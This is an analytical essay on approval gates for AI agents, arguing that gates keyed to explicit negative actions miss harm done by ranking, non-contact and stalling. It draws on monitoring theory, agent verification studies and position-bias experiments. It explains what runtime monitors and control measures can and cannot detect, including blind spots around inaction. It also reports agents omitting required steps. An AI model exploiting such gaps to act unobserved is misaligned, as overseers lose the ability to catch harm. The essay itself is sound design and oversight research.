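# Approval gates for AI agents and harm by omission, ranking and delay

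## Approval gates and the harms in question

An approval gate is a point where an AI agent must stop until a person approves its next step. Companies put gates before steps that could do obvious damage, such as paying out money, deleting records or refusing someone a benefit. But an agent can also harm someone by placing them low on a list, never writing to them, or leaving their case open for months, and none of this necessarily triggers a gate.

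### Agents, tool calls and gates

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's AI models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds that an agent plans with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal the user has set. The framework also separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how much it can decide for itself when carrying out a task). An approval gate reduces the agent's autonomy at one point without changing its action-space, since the agent keeps the tool but needs approval to use it.

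The language model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies the details the function needs. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and runs the function. OpenAI's developer documentation *Guardrails and human review* describes a customer-support agent with a tool named "cancel_order". When a user asks to cancel order 123, the model produces a call to that tool with the number 123. The order is unchanged until the software runs the function, and an approval gate operates in that interval.

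Approval gates always work in much the same way. The model proposes a call, and the software compares it with a set of rules. In the cancellation example, the rule is a single setting with which the developer has flagged "cancel_order" as needing approval. The software then pauses the run, records an interruption instead of running the tool, and saves the run's state. A person approves or rejects the call, and the run resumes from the saved state, executing the call only if the person approved it.

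Rule matching can be more elaborate than checking one flag. Claude Code, a programming agent, has an "auto" mode in which the first matching rule wins, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user's own allow, ask and deny rules come first. Reading files and editing them inside the working folder are then allowed without asking the user, with a few exceptions. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that reviews the action in the user's place. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, the software goes back to asking the user. The first reviewer may therefore be a machine, but it still reviews proposed actions.

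A pause can also last a long time. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from Cloudflare, which hosts agents, includes a gate that can hold a task for months. Its sample code for an expense claim gives the approver seven days, and a companion example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* gives similar advice and warns that agents will otherwise stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. These timers all start when an agent asks for approval, so they protect a request waiting for a reviewer rather than a member of the public waiting for the agent.

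### What sets off a gate today

A gate's trigger is the condition that activates it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives a large, irreversible financial transaction as its example of a decision too important to delegate. The paper leaves open which interactions need human approval. Vendors and governments have since offered answers that look rather alike.

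Guidance on approval gates cites irreversibility most often. AWS recommends sorting actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent takes actions in the lowest tier on its own, tells an operator about those in the middle tier, and needs approval for those in the highest. Money and effects on the outside world are the next most common concerns. Cloudflare says payments, deletions and external communications need oversight, while OpenAI suggests a pause before cancellations, edits and shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system). By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks mass deletion on cloud storage, releases to live systems, and the sending of sensitive data to outside addresses.

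Products on the market follow the same pattern. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, drawing on public information and correspondence with developers. Agents that work through a command line ask for approval before editing files or running commands. Agents that operate a web browser ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. On six of the business platforms in the index, an event such as a new email or a database change can trigger a deployed agent, which then carries out the task without human involvement. An agent that handles a public office's incoming applications would most resemble these event-triggered agents.

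Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Its maintainers (2026) describe four yes-or-no labels that a tool may carry and that a gate can use: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive rather than additive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. An application can skip the confirmation step for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. It should treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive, but the maintainers advise developers to label additive operations as non-destructive. Adding a priority score to someone's file is additive, so it would be labelled non-destructive under this advice, and none of the four labels records who ends up worse off.

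Official guidance is similar to the vendors' lists. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The trade outlet TechInformed reported that the agencies want human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

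Singapore's list is the broadest of these. IMDA recommends checkpoints for irreversible actions, such as sending communications and making payments, and for high-stakes ones, including final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law. An office that applied the high-stakes criterion to its own casework would naturally require human sign-off on refusals. IMDA also recommends approval for atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and for anything above limits that users set for themselves. Elsewhere in the framework, it warns that agents may act unfairly in hiring, choosing suppliers or paying out grants. Unfairness is not on the list of checkpoints, so an unfair ranking would need approval only if it also counted as high-stakes or atypical, or met another listed criterion.

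Some rankings do have approval gates. In one of the case studies that IMDA collected, X0PA, a recruitment software company whose agents match and score candidates, keeps a human checkpoint at both shortlisting and final selection, and shows recruiters the reasons for each ranking. Another company, Dayos, scored types of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of those every two weeks. Both companies first considered what was at stake, then identified the steps that mattered. The technical means to gate rankings already exist, so their practice suggests that such gates are rare because few people have decided that a ranking matters.

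Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls gives some idea of how often the usual triggers would apply. 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are fairly reassuring about destructive acts, although an AI model made the classifications and the researchers could not reconstruct how single calls added up over time. The sample also covers only actions that agents took. It can include an email sent to a customer, which the researchers count as irreversible, but not one that an agent should have sent and didn't.

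### Losing out without a refusal

Denying, deleting, suspending and terminating are explicit negative actions, meaning recorded steps that are plainly adverse. The affected person is someone whose prospects depend on what the agent does. They are usually not its user and may not know that an agent is involved. The agent can affect them in three other ways. Deprioritising means ranking them lower for attention or resources. Non-contact means never sending a message, offer or request that they needed. Stalling means keeping their case open without deciding it.

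People tend to call all three harms omissions, which causes confusion. Strictly, an omission is a failure to do something that the agent could have done and that would have left a person better off. Deprioritising is normally a positive act. The agent writes a ranking or contacts somebody else first, and the person further down loses out as a side effect. The agent does this through a timestamped tool call, which a rule could have blocked if anyone had written one. When the agent truly does nothing, it sends no message and changes no status, so there is no tool call for a rule to match.

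Stalling can be an act or an omission. An agent that sets a case to "pending" has acted, while an agent that never returns to the file has not, though the applicant waits just as long either way. The difference matters when designing controls, because one more rule would let a gate catch the first agent, but no rule about proposed calls will catch the second. It also matters ethically. Ranking is an act, so the belief that omissions weigh less than acts does not by itself justify harm done by ranking.

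### A housing office with 200 appointments

Suppose that a housing-support office receives 1,000 applications a month and has 200 appointments with caseworkers, and that an appointment is the only way to get help. Its agent may rank applications, write to applicants, request documents and mark cases pending. One tool, "deny", needs a human signature. An ordinary month might go like this:

| What the agent does | Applicants | Messages sent | Signatures needed |
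|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks the application high and offers an appointment | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Asks for another document and marks the case pending | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Ranks the application low and takes no further step | 550 | 0 | 0 |

At the end of the month, 800 people have had no help, and nothing has triggered the approval gate, even though nothing has malfunctioned. If the office had told its agent to close every unsuccessful application with a refusal, the same month would have produced 800 requests for a signature. If the 800 stay in the pool, 1,800 people compete for the next 200 appointments. After a year at this rate, the office has 9,600 open cases and has issued no denials.

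With 200 appointments, 800 applicants will go without however anyone sorts them, but the agent decides which 800 and whether they find out. An applicant who is refused in the first week can try a charity or another office, or contest the decision if the office allows it. An applicant whose case is still pending has less reason to do any of those things.

The number of people the agent has harmed therefore depends on the baseline, the situation with which each person's outcome is compared. If the baseline is getting an appointment, all 800 are worse off, though the agent could have given any of them an appointment only by taking one from someone else. If the baseline is a fair ordering by need, the number may be quite small. For example, if the agent wrongly puts 60 applicants ahead of 60 needier ones, it has wronged 60 people. If the baseline is a prompt and honest "no", the number includes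 everyone who waited weeks for an answer that was never likely to come.

Reversibility is also hard to judge here. The agent can rewrite its ranking tomorrow, so by the usual test the ranking is a low-risk step. But the appointments run out during the month. For the person in position 201, the ranking becomes irreversible when someone else takes the last slot, and the agent makes no call concerning that person at that point.

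Adding more of the standard triggers doesn't obviously help. Suppose the office adopts the Singaporean criterion and requires approval for every outgoing message. A reviewer would then see 450 drafts, 200 offering an appointment and 250 asking for a document, but still nothing about the 550 applicants whom the agent never contacted. The requirement would also make contacting those applicants slightly more trouble.

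The gate on "deny" works as the office intended. No applicant receives a formal refusal from software alone, and the reviewer has one definite step to judge when the gate fires. This is valuable because reviewers' attention is limited and some existing laws tie human review to particular kinds of decisions. A gate that fired for all 800 applicants could easily be worse than one that fired for none, if the reviewer ended up approving everything unread. The office still has to choose what should trigger human review. It could keep the explicit negative action as the trigger, or use something else, such as an applicant's place in the ranking, the time since anyone last handled the file, or the pattern of who gets appointments and who doesn't.

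## Why a gate that watches actions cannot see inaction

The housing office could add more tools to its gate's list, but the gate would still miss the 550 applicants for whom the agent did nothing further, because it only checks actions. Computer scientists found this limit decades before AI agents existed, when they studied which rules one program can enforce on another by watching it run. Their results show what an approval gate can enforce and what else a control on inaction would need.

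### Safety and liveness

In a 1977 paper on proving programs correct, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. "No refusal goes out without a signature" is a safety property, and "Every applicant eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property.

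Alpern and Schneider defined this distinction precisely in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that comply with it. A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable point, such as an unsigned refusal, and nothing that happens later can repair the breach. A liveness property can always be satisfied by some continuation of the run, however badly it has gone so far.

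For the housing office, let applies(a, i) mean that applicant a applies at step i, and answered(a, j) that a gets an answer at step j. The requirement that everyone eventually gets an answer is then:

∀a ∀i [ applies(a, i) → ∃j > i : answered(a, j) ]

In words, every application is answered at some later step. The log of the office's first year ends with 9,600 cases open. If the office then answered those applicants, one per step, and nobody else applied, the longer record would satisfy the formula. Every finite record can be extended in this way, so no finite record violates the formula. An auditor reading the log could see that people had waited a very long time, but couldn't point to a line where the office broke the rule.

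Some rules about queues are safety properties. Alpern and Schneider's examples include first come, first served, because serving a later request before an earlier one happens at a definite step. By the same reasoning, "never offer an appointment while a needier applicant is waiting" is a safety property if the office has some measure of need. A gate on offers could enforce this rule, but an agent that never offered anyone an appointment would also comply. According to the programming newsletter Computer Things, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. Deadlines, discussed below, are an exception.

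### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a monitor judges each run by itself, using only the steps so far, and must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that every rule such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, though there are some safety properties it cannot enforce.

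One of Schneider's examples is close to the housing office's problem. In it, a policy forbids denying anyone a resource forever. However long someone has waited, the program could still give them access later, so the monitor is never justified in stepping in.

An approval gate belongs to the same family. It pauses the agent instead of terminating it, and the agent may try something else after a rejection, but Schneider notes that replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one makes no material difference to the analysis. Unlike Schneider's monitors, a human reviewer has knowledge that appears in no log, but the reviewer can apply it only to the calls that the gate presents.

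A gate cannot enforce some fairness rules for another reason. Schneider's example is information flow rules, which restrict what someone can infer from a program's behaviour. Whether one value influences another depends partly on what would have happened in other possible runs, and a monitor observes only the actual run. A rule that an applicant's surname must not affect their rank is of this kind. The month's log contains only the ranking made with the real surnames, but the rule concerns the rankings the agent would have made with different ones. The office can test for this by rerunning the agent on altered applications, but not by checking proposed calls one at a time.

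Monitors that can suppress an action the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf do somewhat better. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that these monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties. One example is the rule that a program which does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back the program's actions while letting the program continue as if they had gone through. When the program attempts the audit, the monitor releases everything. If the program never attempts it, none of the held actions takes effect.

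This technique is less useful to the housing office than it sounds. It ensures the audit happens by withholding everything else, so if an agent never answered some applicants, the monitor would also withhold its help to the others. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor also cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply.

Their result also does not cover the rule that the office needs. They consider a program under the rule that it must eventually close each resource it opens. If the program always opens the next resource before closing the previous one, it obeys the rule, but the resources are never all closed at once, so the monitor can never safely release what it has held. Their monitors can enforce the rule for a single resource but not in general. A busy office is in the same position, because new applications arrive before the agent has answered the old ones.

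In this model, even a monitor that can insert actions does so only in response to the program's next attempted action. If the program attempts nothing, the monitor has no input that would lead it to insert an action.

### A deadline needs a clock and a further act

"Eventually" is a weak promise in any case, since an answer after fifty years would keep it. Suppose the office promises an answer within 30 days instead:

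∀a ∀i [ applies(a, i) → ∃j > i : answered(a, j) ∧ time(j) ≤ time(i) + 30 days ]

The office's promise to answer each applicant within thirty days is a safety property, because once the thirtieth day has passed without an answer, no later answer can undo the breach. Schneider makes the same point about availability, which becomes a safety property once the policy sets a maximum waiting time.

A gate still can't enforce the rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues explain why by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can only observe a tick of the clock, because stopping a program doesn't stop time.

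They compare two rules. The first forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by counting ticks after a failure and blocking any login that comes too early. The second requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If three ticks pass after a request with no delivery, the program is still within the rule, so the monitor has no reason to stop it. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent a tick. It therefore cannot enforce the second rule, even though both are safety properties in the ordinary sense.

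Detecting a missed deadline requires a record of when each application arrived and a clock that produces its own events. A log of tool calls alone would have no entry showing that the deadline had passed. Once the log includes clock ticks, a system can violate a safety property by doing nothing for long enough.

Correcting an omission takes a further action beyond halting the agent. Suppose the monitor notices an unanswered application on day 29 and halts the agent. On day 31 the applicant still has no answer, and neither does anyone whose case was waiting behind it. The formal version of the delivery rule exempts a system that stops before the deadline, but somebody still has to send the applicant an answer, or the software has to pass the file to a person who will. The length of the deadline and the choice of who receives the file are policy questions.

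### Approval rules and obligations for agents

Researchers have begun to apply this kind of formal monitoring to AI agents. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general approval rules and ran them over recorded agent sessions. The rules cover:

- destructive actions, such as deleting or cancelling
- the removal of protections
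- payments and other financial commitments
- sending or sharing data externally
- operating devices and changing settings

All five have the same form. The first fires when this condition holds:

destructive(a) ∧ ¬⧫ approved(a)

The symbol ⧫ means "at some earlier point", so the rule flags a destructive action that nobody approved beforehand. Together the rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 attack sequences in one collection and 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in another. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, largely because the recordings contained hardly any approvals. In practice the rules detected risky types of action, and Kekatos and colleagues consider them better suited to sorting cases for human review than to blocking calls.

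Each rule applies when an action is attempted and checks for an earlier approval. Adding a time limit doesn't change this. For example, one of the team's timed rules permits a data export only if someone consented within the previous 24 hours. The limit applies to the age of the consent, so if no export takes place, nothing happens when the consent expires.

The monitor also ignores any step outside the five classes. It assigns classes by keywords in tool names, so a tool called "set_status" would count as a change of settings, while one called "rank_applications" would match no class. A sixth class could cover rankings, but not a failure to contact someone.

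*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does check for missing steps. Before acting, the agent writes a plan, and a verifier tries to prove that every path through it follows the rules, including rules about what must follow an action. While the agent works, a monitor checks each proposed call against the safety rules. When the task ends, the software checks that the agent has taken the required follow-up steps. One rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. An ordinary guardrail can block a write that lacks an earlier read, but it cannot make the later read happen.

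Soteria's agents broke none of the formalised rules on 207 tasks with any of four models, while the best result for a competing system was 93% of tasks without a violation. Soteria also reduced omissions. On a set of retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without guardrails made the expected change to the customer's records in only 57% of the cases that called for one. In one case it made 11 calls to look up the customer, the order and the products, then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. A monitor that only blocked calls could not have supplied the missing change. With Soteria, Claude made the required changes every time, and its success rate on the retail tasks rose from 46.5% to 90.4%. He and colleagues attribute this to the plan, which spells out what to change and when.

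Soteria's final check relies on the task ending. "Eventually" then means "before the task finishes", which software can test on a finite record. The housing office could treat each application as a separate task, but a stalled application never finishes, so the final check would never run on it unless a time limit ended the task.

AgenticRei, the prototype described in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026), does track deadlines. It attaches obligations to permissions. For example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the chief information security officer. The system registers this obligation with a deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it. It does not force the agent to send the notice, and relies instead on deadline tracking and later audits. The paper illustrates the design with worked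 policies but does not measure how often agents comply.

In these examples, an obligation begins when the agent does something that the policy permits. The housing office could require a decision within 30 days of each document request, which would protect the 250 applicants who received one. To protect the other 550, the duty would have to begin with the ranking or, more reliably, with the arrival of the application. Because an application's arrival isn't an action by the agent, a duty that starts there would apply even if the agent never opened the file.

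*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) helps separate the effect of blocking wrong actions from the effect of prompting right ones. In its experiment, agents worked through procurement projects in which a user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and repeated others. The language model Qwen3-235B, without reasoning at each turn, successfully completed 38% of the projects when it had only the conversation. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and explicit instructions at each turn, such as to execute a step now, raised it to 84%. When the software also refused actions that conflicted with the project's state, the success rate reached 98%.

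Much of the improvement therefore came before the software blocked anything. Errors, including omissions, can remain despite the gate, because refusing a wrong step doesn't carry out the right one. The set-up also helped in one respect, since the user asked for each step and so gave the software an occasion to issue an instruction. Someone whose file is pending may not send such a request.

Zhang and colleagues also used PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent recognises from a cue that something is due. On this test, showing the agent the record worked at least as well as instructions or enforcement. With a smaller model, enforcement did worse than the conversation alone because the software was unreliable at judging what was due. A control on omissions can therefore do harm if it misjudges which actions are missing. This is a reason to use simple triggers, such as a date of arrival, rather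 than infer from free text what an agent should be doing.

### Doing nothing as the baseline

The same gap appears in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, looked for a way to stop agents from causing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. Their agent receives its usual reward minus a penalty. The penalty compares the actual state of the world at time t, written sₜ, with a baseline state s′ₜ. In one version, the baseline is the state that the world would have been in if the agent had done nothing from the start:

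d(sₜ ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max( R(s′ₜ ; s) − R(sₜ ; s), 0 )

Here S is the set of possible states, and R(x ; s) measures how easily the agent can reach state s from state x. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so R(sₜ ; s) falls for those states and the penalty rises.

If the agent does nothing, the actual state and the baseline state are identical, chance events aside. Each difference in the sum is then R(sₜ ; s) − R(sₜ ; s) = 0, so the penalty is zero whatever happens to anyone in the meantime. In the "stepwise" version, the baseline is what would have followed if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. If the agent does nothing at that step, the penalty is again zero.

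Choosing an inaction baseline made sense because it removes the agent's incentive to interfere with changes it didn't cause. If the baseline were the starting state, the agent would be penalized for those changes and could reduce its penalty by preventing them. In one of the paper's test environments, a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt, and an agent with a starting-state baseline can score better by taking the sushi away.

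In the housing office, however, the agent would incur a penalty for giving someone an appointment, because doing so rules out the futures in which another applicant has that slot. It would incur none for leaving all 200 slots empty. A sensible reward for filling appointments would outweigh the penalty. But if the reward leaves something out, such as telling the other 800 applicants where they stand, the penalty does not correct the omission.

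Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, leave the choice of baseline open. For an action a that leads to outcome y in circumstances x, they define harm by comparison with a default action ā. With a finite number of possible outcomes, the definition is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P( Y_ā = y* | a, x, y ) · max( 0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y) )

Y_ā is the outcome that the default action would have produced, y* ranges over its possible values, and U measures how good the result is. Applied to one person, the formula gives how much better off they would have been if the agent had taken the default action in the same circumstances. If they would have been worse off, the harm is zero.

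Suppose that an appointment is worth 10 to an applicant, help from a charity 4 and continued waiting 0. The agent leaves the application untouched, and the applicant goes on waiting. The harm then depends on the default:

| Default action | What the applicant would have had | Harm of leaving the file untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Continued waiting (0) | 0 |
| Send a prompt refusal | Help from a charity (4) | 4 |
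| Offer appointments to the 200 neediest applicants | An appointment (10) if among the 200, otherwise continued waiting (0) | 10 or 0 |

The rows differ only in the default, which the formula takes as given. If the default is to do nothing, leaving a file untouched is harmless by definition, just as it carries no penalty under the inaction baseline. For the omission to count as harm, someone must first specify what the agent should have done, much as a court in a negligence case must decide what a reasonable person would have done.

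## How ranking decides who gets attention

Whether a ranking should have an approval gate depends on how much harm a low place does. In the housing office, anyone ranked below the top 200 gets no appointment. In many other settings, a person picks from a list that software has sorted and gives less attention to applicants who are low on it. Researchers have measured this loss of attention in experiments with hotels, academic papers and search results, and have run a few experiments with job candidates.

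### Examination and acceptance

Researchers who study web search often split an item's chance of selection into two parts. For an item i at rank k:

P(chosen | i, k) = e(k) · a(i)

Here e(k) is the chance that the reader examines the item at rank k, and a(i) is the chance that the reader accepts item i after examining it. Suppose a caseworker who read a certain applicant's file would offer her help with probability 0.6. If the caseworker opens 90% of files at rank 10 but only 5% at rank 600, the applicant's chance of getting help is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% at rank 10 and 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% at rank 600. The position effect is this difference in an item's chance of being accepted that comes only from its place in the list. The housing office is an extreme case, in which e(k) is 1 for the first 200 places and 0 for the rest.

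Ordinary records don't show how large the position effect is. A decent ranking puts better items at the top, so readers would choose those items more often even if they read the whole list. Shuffling the list separates the effect of position from the effect of quality. In a random order, items at rank 1 are on average no better than those at rank 10, so if readers still choose from rank 1 three times as often, the difference must come from position. Swapping two items also works, because the same item then appears in both places.

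The model also assumes that an item's rank doesn't affect what the reader thinks of it. But readers who trust the list may accept an item more readily because it is at the top, and then a(i) has to become a(i, k). A control that makes staff open more files would fix the problem of files going unread, but it wouldn't stop staff from favoring the top items because they trust the list.

### Hotels, papers and search results

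The travel website Expedia ran an experiment in which some shoppers saw hotels in random order and others saw the site's usual ranking. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 of these searches, about a third of them in random order. Clicking on a hotel opened a page with more pictures and reviews, so a click roughly corresponds to examination and a purchase to acceptance. The table compares the top positions with position 21 and below when the order was random, after adjusting for price, stars and other hotel features.

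| Position in the random order | Difference in chance of a click | Difference in chance of purchase after a click |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | +6.2 points | 0.0 points |
| 6–10 | +2.7 points | −0.1 points |
| 11–15 | +1.4 points | −0.1 points |
| 16–20 | +0.8 points | −0.2 points |

Shoppers clicked on the average hotel only about 4% of the time, so six points is a big advantage. None of the differences in the last column is distinguishable from zero. Rank influenced which hotels people looked at, but apparently not what they thought of them. Under Expedia's usual ranking, shoppers were also more likely to buy the higher hotels after clicking, presumably because Expedia had ranked better hotels higher.

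A similar pattern in casework would be easy to miss. An auditor who checked only the files that caseworkers had opened would find that rank made no difference to the outcome, because its whole effect would be on the files that nobody opened.

Ursu also found evidence about why people click near the top. Expedia reserved a few positions for advertisements offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. Such an advertisement pushes the next hotel down one place without changing its order relative to the other hotels, so shoppers have no reason to think less of that hotel. They were still less likely to click on it. Ursu concludes that the effort of going further down a list discourages clicks, even when shoppers don't take a low rank as a sign of low quality.

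Moving one place in the ranking has a modest effect. Ursu estimated the average position effect at $2.64 in the dissertation and $1.92 in the published version of *The Power of Rankings*. An earlier study without random ordering estimated it at as much as $35. However, the Expedia data include only searches with at least one click, so they leave out shoppers who looked at a randomly ordered list and gave up.

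Position can also influence experts with a professional interest in the list. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, emails more than 23,000 subscribers a list of its new papers every Monday. The order depended on when staff finished processing each paper, which made it effectively random. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) compared papers sent out in the same week. The first paper on the list got 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations, which affect academic careers.

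Second place brought no statistically significant benefit, while the last paper on the list gained views and downloads but not citations. The estimated advantage of first place was larger in lists of more than 20 papers and smaller in July and August, when academics may have more time to read. For subscribers at universities, first place still brought about 28% more views. Feenberg and colleagues think most readers were skimming. After seeing the results, the NBER began to randomise the order separately for each email.

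Rank can also affect what people accept. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eye movements as they searched with Google. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. To find out whether the first result was better, the researchers secretly swapped the top two for some students and asked separate judges to rate the results. In the swapped condition, the judges preferred the result shown second in 36 searches. Students clicked only the first result in ten of these and only the second in seven. When the judges preferred the result shown first, the split was 15 to 1.

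So the students responded to quality, but they also favored the top result because it was at the top. When the researchers reversed the whole list, students looked at more results and the average rank of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03, which suggests that people partly compensate for a bad ranking if it is bad enough to notice. Only 16 students across the three conditions had usable eye-tracking data. The data are also old, and a later eye-tracking study is titled *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*.

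The hotel and search experiments seem to conflict on whether rank affects acceptance, but this may be because participants had different amounts of information. Hotel shoppers decided whether to buy after opening a full page about the hotel, while students in the search experiment decided whether to click after reading a title and a short extract. Rank may matter more when people have little other information. If so, a caseworker who reads whole files should be less swayed by rank than one who sees a name, a score and a one-line summary.

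### Ranked and recommended job candidates

Experiments on lists of people are rarer. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) recruited 1,079 people online to act as employers. Each saw three lists of ten workers, taken from the freelancing site TaskRabbit, and chose four from each list in order of preference. Every list had seven men and three women, and the researchers picked lists with most of the women in the bottom half.

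The participants saw the workers in one of three orders: TaskRabbit's own, a random order, or a "fair" ranking that moved women up the list, with a target of 42% for their share of the top places. This is how often they chose women:

| Job and choice | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, first choice | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving, all four choices | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
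| Event staffing, first choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing, all four choices | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping, first choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping, all four choices | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

For moving jobs, a random order doubled the share of women among first choices, although the workers and their records were the same. The effect was much smaller across all four choices. Order therefore matters most when there is only one place to fill, because an employer who will hire four people out of ten has to choose from further down the list anyway.

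The effect also depended on the job. One of the three lists included women with strong records. When participants hired from it for shopping, they put a woman first 47.5% of the time under TaskRabbit's order and 54.2% under the fair ranking. When they hired for moving from the same ten people, the figure rose from 24.6% to 60.7%. Only about 60 participants saw each combination, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but a low rank seems to do more damage when the reader already doubts that kind of candidate.

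All ten workers fitted on one page, so participants didn't need to scroll. The researchers told participants that the algorithm had analysed full résumés they could not see. This gave participants a sensible reason to trust the order, and a caseworker with an official risk score would have much the same reason.

A recommendation is like a ranking with two levels. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely people follow biased recommendations. In the experiment, at the University of Washington, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. They had four minutes to pick three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which let the researchers check that people were paying attention.

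Because participants picked three people, they nearly always had to favour one group. Without AI, they chose a white majority for high-status jobs 49% of the time. That share rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. With moderate bias, which the researchers based on real models, the figures were 75% and 25%, close to the rates at which the simulated AI favoured white candidates. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor still followed them to some extent.

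Wilson and colleagues tested recommendations, not list order, and everyone could read all five résumés. The bias must therefore have arisen mainly because people accepted the recommendations. Requiring the caseworker to look at every file would not have removed it.

Some evidence also comes from real recruitment, though it does not isolate the effect of rank. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research on recruitment platforms in which people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4–19% fewer contact messages from recruiters than other citizens. This gap could arise without anyone being rejected for a job, and software that learns from recruiters' past choices could repeat it.

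### When a language model reads the list

In the housing office, a language model may be reading the list. If the agent reads many applications at once and picks out the neediest applicants, the order of the applications could influence its choice. If the office's database sorts files by surname, Adams would then have a better chance than Young before anyone had considered their circumstances.

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested how well models pick the one right answer from lists of different lengths. In one task, models chose a diagnosis using hospital records. The researchers spread the right answers evenly through the lists, so about 20% of a model's choices should have fallen in the first fifth. With 160 options, the share was 46% for Qwen3-30B, 69% for Phi-4-mini and 81% for Llama-3.1-8B. Renumbering the options in reverse made little difference, so the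 models were favouring early positions rather than low numbers.

These are fairly small models. GPT-5.4, a much stronger one that OpenAI has since replaced, did better, but its accuracy on the same task still fell from 98.5% with five options to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. The results cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether its mistakes also favoured the top of the list. An office that tested its agent on five applications at a time could still badly misjudge how it would handle 1,000.

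Adding options hurt performance much more than adding thousands of words of irrelevant text, so prompt length did not fully explain the problem. Asking the model to reason step by step improved accuracy but did little to reduce its preference for early options. Dividing the options into small groups and advancing the winners to the next round worked better, as did running the comparison several times in different orders and combining the results. With 160 options, each of these two methods raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by roughly 20 percentage points.

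*Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) applies reasoning similar to that of the Expedia experiment to recruitment, with a model making the choices instead of shoppers. It treats each choice as a mixture of the model's real preference among the candidates, a bias toward certain labels such as "A", and an effect of where each résumé appears. Shuffling the labels and résumés makes it possible to average out the last two.

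A person's rank could also change because of who else applied. Valkanova (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested for the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior candidate makes a similar but better one look more appealing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both showed this effect when they acted as recruiters.

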